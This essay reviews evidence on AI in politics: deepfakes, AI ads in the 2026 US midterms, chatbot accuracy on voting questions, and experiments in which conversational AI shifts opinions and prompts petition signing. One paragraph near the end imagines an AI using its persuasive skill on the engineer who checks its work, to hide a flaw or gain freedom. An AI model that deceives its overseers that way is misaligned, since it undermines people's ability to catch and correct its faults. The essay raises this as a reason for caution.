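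People who see a fake tend to believe it if it fits what they already think. A partisan who is sure the other candidate is corrupt will accept a blurry photograph from the wrong year, so a forger gains little by making a perfect fake. Kapoor and Narayanan think it is extremely hard to persuade people on the other side to believe something false, with or without AI.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) disagrees that cost and distribution were the main limits. It found that influencers, political consultants and other creators often made their use of AI obvious, because hiding it could bring legal trouble or damage their reputations. If so, the harm was small partly because creators feared being caught, and the charges over the Biden call gave them reason to. The alarm of 2023 and 2024 may then have prevented some of the harm people feared. Demand still explains the pet story better, since the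 story did not need AI to spread widely.

### Ads and chatbots in 2025 and 2026

Campaigns used AI more openly after 2024. In New York's 2025 mayoral race, Andrew Cuomo drew widespread criticism for AI-made ads about his rival Zohran Mamdani, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. Mamdani, who won, used AI chatbots to organise volunteers.

The use of AI in political ads rose sharply with the midterms of November 2026. By early September, Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had identified 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the project's count reached 220 ads and $137 million in October, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026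 midterms* (2026) reports that the final figure was $187 million and that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

This was still less than 3% of all political advertising, which had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). The October figures also support the argument about distribution. They work out at about $620,000 per ad, even though AI can make this kind of video very cheaply, because campaigns still had to buy the airtime.

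Some of the ads were fabrications. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11". Others are harder to classify. Republicans produced a fake video of the Texas Democrat James Talarico reading aloud social media posts he had actually written. More than 70% of AI campaign videos had no AI disclosure, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

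Talarico won his race, and Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, concluded after the vote that the ads had not worked. We can't tell that from the results. Republicans bought most of the AI ads and lost badly, but without the ads they might have lost by more, or by less if the ads put voters off. A useful test would compare an AI ad with an ordinary attack ad shown to similar voters, because most of the groups that ran AI ads would have attacked their opponents anyway.

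AI also reached voters outside of ads. Early in October, OpenAI said it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to place almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets under the names of seven invented reporters. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in Brennan Center tests, chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, even ones they had made.

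Chatbots can also mislead voters without anyone intending it. In a Pew survey, 8% of American adults said they had asked a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an audit in which chatbots answered most questions about when, where and how to vote correctly 92–95% of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish. If that 8%, or about 20 million people, had each asked one such question, more than a million would have received a wrong answer, and a database of deepfakes would not include these cases.

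### From messages to conversations

Early experiments on AI persuasion tested single messages. Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, and co-authors found that when people read one political message written by AI, each increase in the model's size added less persuasive power than the one before. A likely reason is that once a model can write 200 clear words in favour of a policy, a larger model can't fit many more arguments into the same space, and it still can't answer the reader's objections.

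In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for nine minutes on average with a model that argued for the statement, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

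The average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points on a scale of agreement, which does not mean that 9.4% of people changed sides. Talking to GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the original effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared the things that might make a model more persuasive:

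| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 |
| A hundred times more | +3.2 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | +3.5 |
| Small open model with a second model choosing its replies | about +3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Information about the person | +0.4 |

The second model in the fourth row was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies change people's minds. At every turn, it chose the draft it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12. This selection made another model, small enough to run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A law like California's SB 53, which covers only models trained with enormous computing power, would not cover the smaller model.

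Models persuaded people mainly by making many factual-sounding claims, and the claims became less accurate as their number grew. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, because telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive.

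In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and in messages of about 50 words. Its advantage therefore came from how much it could say, around 37 checkable claims in a conversation instead of 12.

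When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. So a campaign would have to talk to voters close to polling day, or keep talking to them.

### Signing and giving

Changing people's opinions does little for a campaign if they don't act on them. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates.

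The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These are large effects for a seven-minute conversation. In the first experiment, people also gave slightly more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition, about 8 pence on average.

The versions of the AI that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero in the first experiment (0.05) and weak in the second (0.18). With only 15 versions in the first experiment and eight in the second, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. But a separate result supports the finding. Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, arguing with facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at producing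 signatures.

AI mostly changed the attitudes of people who had not supported the petition, but won signatures mostly from people who already did. A campaign would therefore need different chatbots to convert opponents and to get its own supporters to turn out.

### The voter who doesn't reply

In the formula for how a harm grows, the 78 deepfakes and the ads of 2026 are evidence about attempts, which became cheaper to prepare but not much cheaper to deliver. The experiments on messages and conversations are evidence about the success rate. The petitions and the later follow-ups are evidence about damage per success, because they show whether people act on their changed views and how long the change lasts.

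A chatbot can persuade only voters who take part in the conversation. The experiments ensured this by paying people, but campaigns have to persuade voters to start. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, describes companies that train bots to text like a candidate, hold thousands of conversations at once and record what each voter wants. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that one of these companies, Convos, messaged more than a million voters in a Wisconsin Supreme Court race and had just over 10,000 conversations, so about 99 in 100 people did not take part. The figures probably come from the company, which has no reason to understate them.

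If each of those 10,000 conversations had been as effective as the ones in the second petition experiment, they would have produced about 2,000 extra actions, or two for every 1,000 people texted. In the 2018 midterms, ordinary text messages raised turnout by 2.5 per 1,000, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly*. Voting takes more effort than signing a petition, so the comparison favors the bot. Because so few people talk to it, an AI that beats champion debaters may do no better in a real campaign than a reminder to vote.

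Two thousand votes can still decide a close election, and the share of people who reply could rise. Many voters dislike the idea of chatbot outreach. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 3,600 Americans and Britons about outreach by a human or a chatbot. Respondents found the chatbot less acceptable and trusted the organisation using it less. But it did not consistently make them less willing to take part, so disapproval may not keep people from answering.

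Hundreds of millions of people already talk to popular chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that trained its chatbot to favour one side could reach voters without having to contact them first, and a government with enough power over the company could make it do so. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that whoever supplies the AI could gain influence even if every campaign had equal access to it.

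The difficulty of getting people's attention matters least in some of the scenarios behind fears of catastrophe. An engineer whose job is to check an AI's work has to read what it writes, and in that respect is more like a paid study participant than a voter. An AI trying to hide a flaw or gain more freedom could use all its persuasive skill on someone who can't ignore it. The experiments concern British policy questions, and an engineer who expects manipulation may be harder to persuade. But they still give a reason not to rely only on human judgement of an AI's own explanations, because in the debating study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt they had been lied to.

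### The cost of a false alarm

The warnings of 2024 followed similar ones about earlier technology. OpenAI held back its largest GPT-2 models in 2019 partly because people might use them to produce misinformation. News outlets raised the same fear in 2023, when Meta released a much more powerful model, LLaMA, for anyone to download. Kapoor and Narayanan trace the pattern back to 1912, when a bill in the US Senate would have made it a crime to retouch a photograph without the subject's consent.

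People who have seen several such warnings prove wrong could reasonably discount the next one, even if it concerns a different danger and comes from different people. A sceptic can now bring up GPT-2 whenever OpenAI says that a model is too dangerous to release. YouGov's polls on extinction are only weak evidence of this effect. Concern was lowest just after the election that deepfakes had been expected to ruin, but it had already been falling and soon recovered. In September 2026, most Americans saw at least a moderate risk of extinction, so any loss of credibility had not stopped them from taking later warnings seriously.

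An experiment could measure how much failed forecasts reduce belief in later warnings. Researchers would remind one group of the failed forecasts of 2024 and give a second group no reminder. A third group could read about a forecast that came true, such as the growth of sexual deepfakes. All participants would then read the same warning about a catastrophe and rate how strongly they believed it.

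Sceptics can make the opposite mistake and assume a harm is absent because it did not appear where people were looking. In 2024, journalists collected fake pictures, recordings and videos, but they could not collect private conversations, which leave no public copy. A list of fakes also does not show how often politicians escape blame by dismissing real footage as AI-generated, which Kapoor and Narayanan call a serious problem. Their view that people on the other side are extremely hard to convince now looks weaker. Among participants in the debating study who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans.

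Anyone can misuse this second lesson, because someone whose prediction fails can always say that the harm took another form. Forecasters can guard against this by saying in advance what would count. "AI threatens democracy" is too vague to be proved wrong, but pollsters could check a forecast that a tenth of American voters will spend ten minutes discussing a candidate with a campaign's bot before the 2028 election. Nobody can test a prediction of extinction in the same way and then learn from the result, so people who make one have more need to publish forecasts of the steps that would come first, such as AI taking over AI research, and to admit it when those steps don't happen on time.
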